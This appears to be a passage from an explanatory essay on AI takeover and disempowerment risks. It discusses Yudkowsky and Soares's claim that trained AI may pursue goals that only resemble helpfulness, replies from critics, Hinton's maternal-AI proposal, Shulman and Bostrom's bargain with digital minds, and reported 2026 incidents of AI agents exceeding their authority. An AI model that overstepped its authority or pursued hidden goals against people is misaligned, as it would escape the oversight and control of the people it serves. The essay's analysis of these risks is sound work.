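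The account has several weak points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios of this kind assume that AI progress continues without interruption. Mass unemployment or political unrest might well interrupt it. People who lost their jobs would still be able to vote. Norway remained a democracy after becoming rich from oil because it already had strong institutions when the oil was found.

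Another objection is that people would have very capable advisers. If AI systems do what their users want, voters could ask them which policies would preserve the public's influence. But good advice might not be enough. Every company might understand that replacing its workers weakens the public and still replace them because its competitors will. Countries face the same problem if human officials and soldiers make them slower than their rivals. Keeping people in charge would take agreements among competitors as well as good intentions.

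It is also unclear who would hold power. If a few people own the AI systems and can still control them, most people lose influence to those owners. For someone without shares or a job, that may be little better than rule by machines. However, breaking up monopolies and spreading ownership would help against a small group of owners but do little about AI systems that nobody controls.

### Whether AI would care about people

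In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that superhuman AI would leave no place for people. They say that developers grow AI systems without understanding them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well, but many different sets of goals could produce the same good behaviour. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for finding energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented sweeteners that taste of sugar and contain almost no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might develop a goal that only resembled helpfulness during training.

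Yudkowsky and Soares then ask whether a superintelligence with such goals would have any use for people. They argue that it could build better workers and, if it wanted company, create companions that pleased it more. It could harm people without hating them if it wanted the materials and energy they live on.

One common reply is that evolution is a poor model of AI training. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in a review that developers have far more control than evolution had, since they can test a system in many situations and correct the faults they find. He added that an AI with imperfect goals need not want to take over. Language models also learn from human writing, so they start with detailed knowledge of what people value. Developers can build on that knowledge, although a model that knows what people value may not care about it.

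Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, objected that Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on a sudden leap in AI ability but barely defends that assumption. If AI improves gradually, developers can study flawed systems before they become dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that methods which work on weak systems may fail on the first one strong enough to overpower humans, and that people won't get a second try.

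Others have suggested that a superintelligence with even a slight concern for people would spare them, because doing so would take so little of its resources. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that this is like expecting a man with $170 billion to give you $77 because he wouldn't miss it. He is right that being able to easily spare something isn't a motive for giving it. But some rich people do give money away, so the suggestion fails only if AI has no concern for people at all, which nobody has shown.

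*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to compare the arguments of guests on a popular podcast, including Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block attacks from other AI, much as spam filters block unwanted email. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee control of superintelligence for ever. He compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine, because the software would have to avoid serious errors for a century or more while rewriting itself. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, so evidence about whether human-level AI will arrive gradually or suddenly bears directly on their dispute.

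The incidents of 2026 in which AI agents exceeded their authority show that today's training doesn't reliably keep systems within their limits, though they don't show that the systems have the goal of harming people.

### Hinton's parents and Shulman and Bostrom's bargain

Geoffrey Hinton thinks people can't keep a more intelligent AI submissive for long. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he suggested building AI that cares for people as a mother cares for her baby. He said a baby and its mother were the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. A baby can't overpower or outwit its mother, but she responds to its crying because she wants it to do well. Hinton admitted he didn't know how to give AI such a motive.

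The example has limits as a model for society. Parental care evolved over millions of years and still fails in some families. A loving mother also overrules her child about bedtime and medicine. People living with a parental AI might be safe and well fed but have little say over their own lives. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li rejected Hinton's picture for a similar reason and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Most parents also hope their children will eventually manage without them, but humanity might never catch up with the AI.

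Trade protects people only while they are useful, and law protects them only while someone strong enough enforces it. An AI that wanted people to flourish would still have a reason to protect them even if neither condition held.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, 2021) considers what humans and AI systems might owe each other. Some future AI systems might be able to suffer or enjoy life, perhaps more intensely than people and using far fewer resources. If so, a rule that maximised total happiness could give them everything, while a rule that counted only humans would permit terrible cruelty to them.

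Shulman and Bostrom look for an arrangement that both humans and digital minds could accept. In one of their examples, digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. If the economy grew a millionfold, the human share would be a hundred times today's entire world output, so humans would be far richer than they are now and digital minds would have given up almost nothing. This depends on enormous growth, since the economy would have to grow ten-thousandfold before the human share even matched today's output.

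If every digital mind could vote and copy itself, whoever could afford the most copies could win any election. A fair society would therefore need rules to prevent this, such as limits on copying or on how many votes a group of copies can cast. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Bostrom and Shulman ask humans to stop treating the difference between brain cells and chips as morally decisive. They also suggest storing AI systems after use, so that later generations can make amends if those systems turn out to have suffered.

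These proposals would give AI systems a reason to see the arrangement as fair, but they can't force a far stronger party to honour it. They work best alongside the kind of goodwill Hinton describes, or with laws that both sides have followed for long enough to trust.

### What each support needs from the interval

Some of these supports take years of investment, lawmaking or practice, while others only need to be in place before AI becomes too powerful to correct. The table compares an interval of about a year with one of decades.

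| Support | Interval of about a year | Interval of decades |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid work** | Weak. Wages can fall before investment catches up or workers retrain. | Stronger, but the cost of compute still caps wages. |
| **Jobs reserved for people** | Holds only where law or custom already protects them. | Governments can extend them, if competitors do the same. |
| **Income from property** | Holds for existing owners while the law lasts. Others need immediate help. | Governments have time to spread ownership. |
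| **Contracts and property rights for AI** | Weak. Each side may expect trade to end soon. | Trust and mutual gains can grow while people remain useful. |
| **Shared law** | Depends on AI systems adopting human courts from the start. | Joint ownership and long habit can make the law costly to abandon. |
| **Human influence over institutions** | Votes and offices may survive on paper, with little time to use them. | Can fade unnoticed, but people have time to resist. |
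| **AI that cares about people** | Can hold, but only if developers succeed before or very early in the interval. | Developers can correct mistakes in weaker systems first. |
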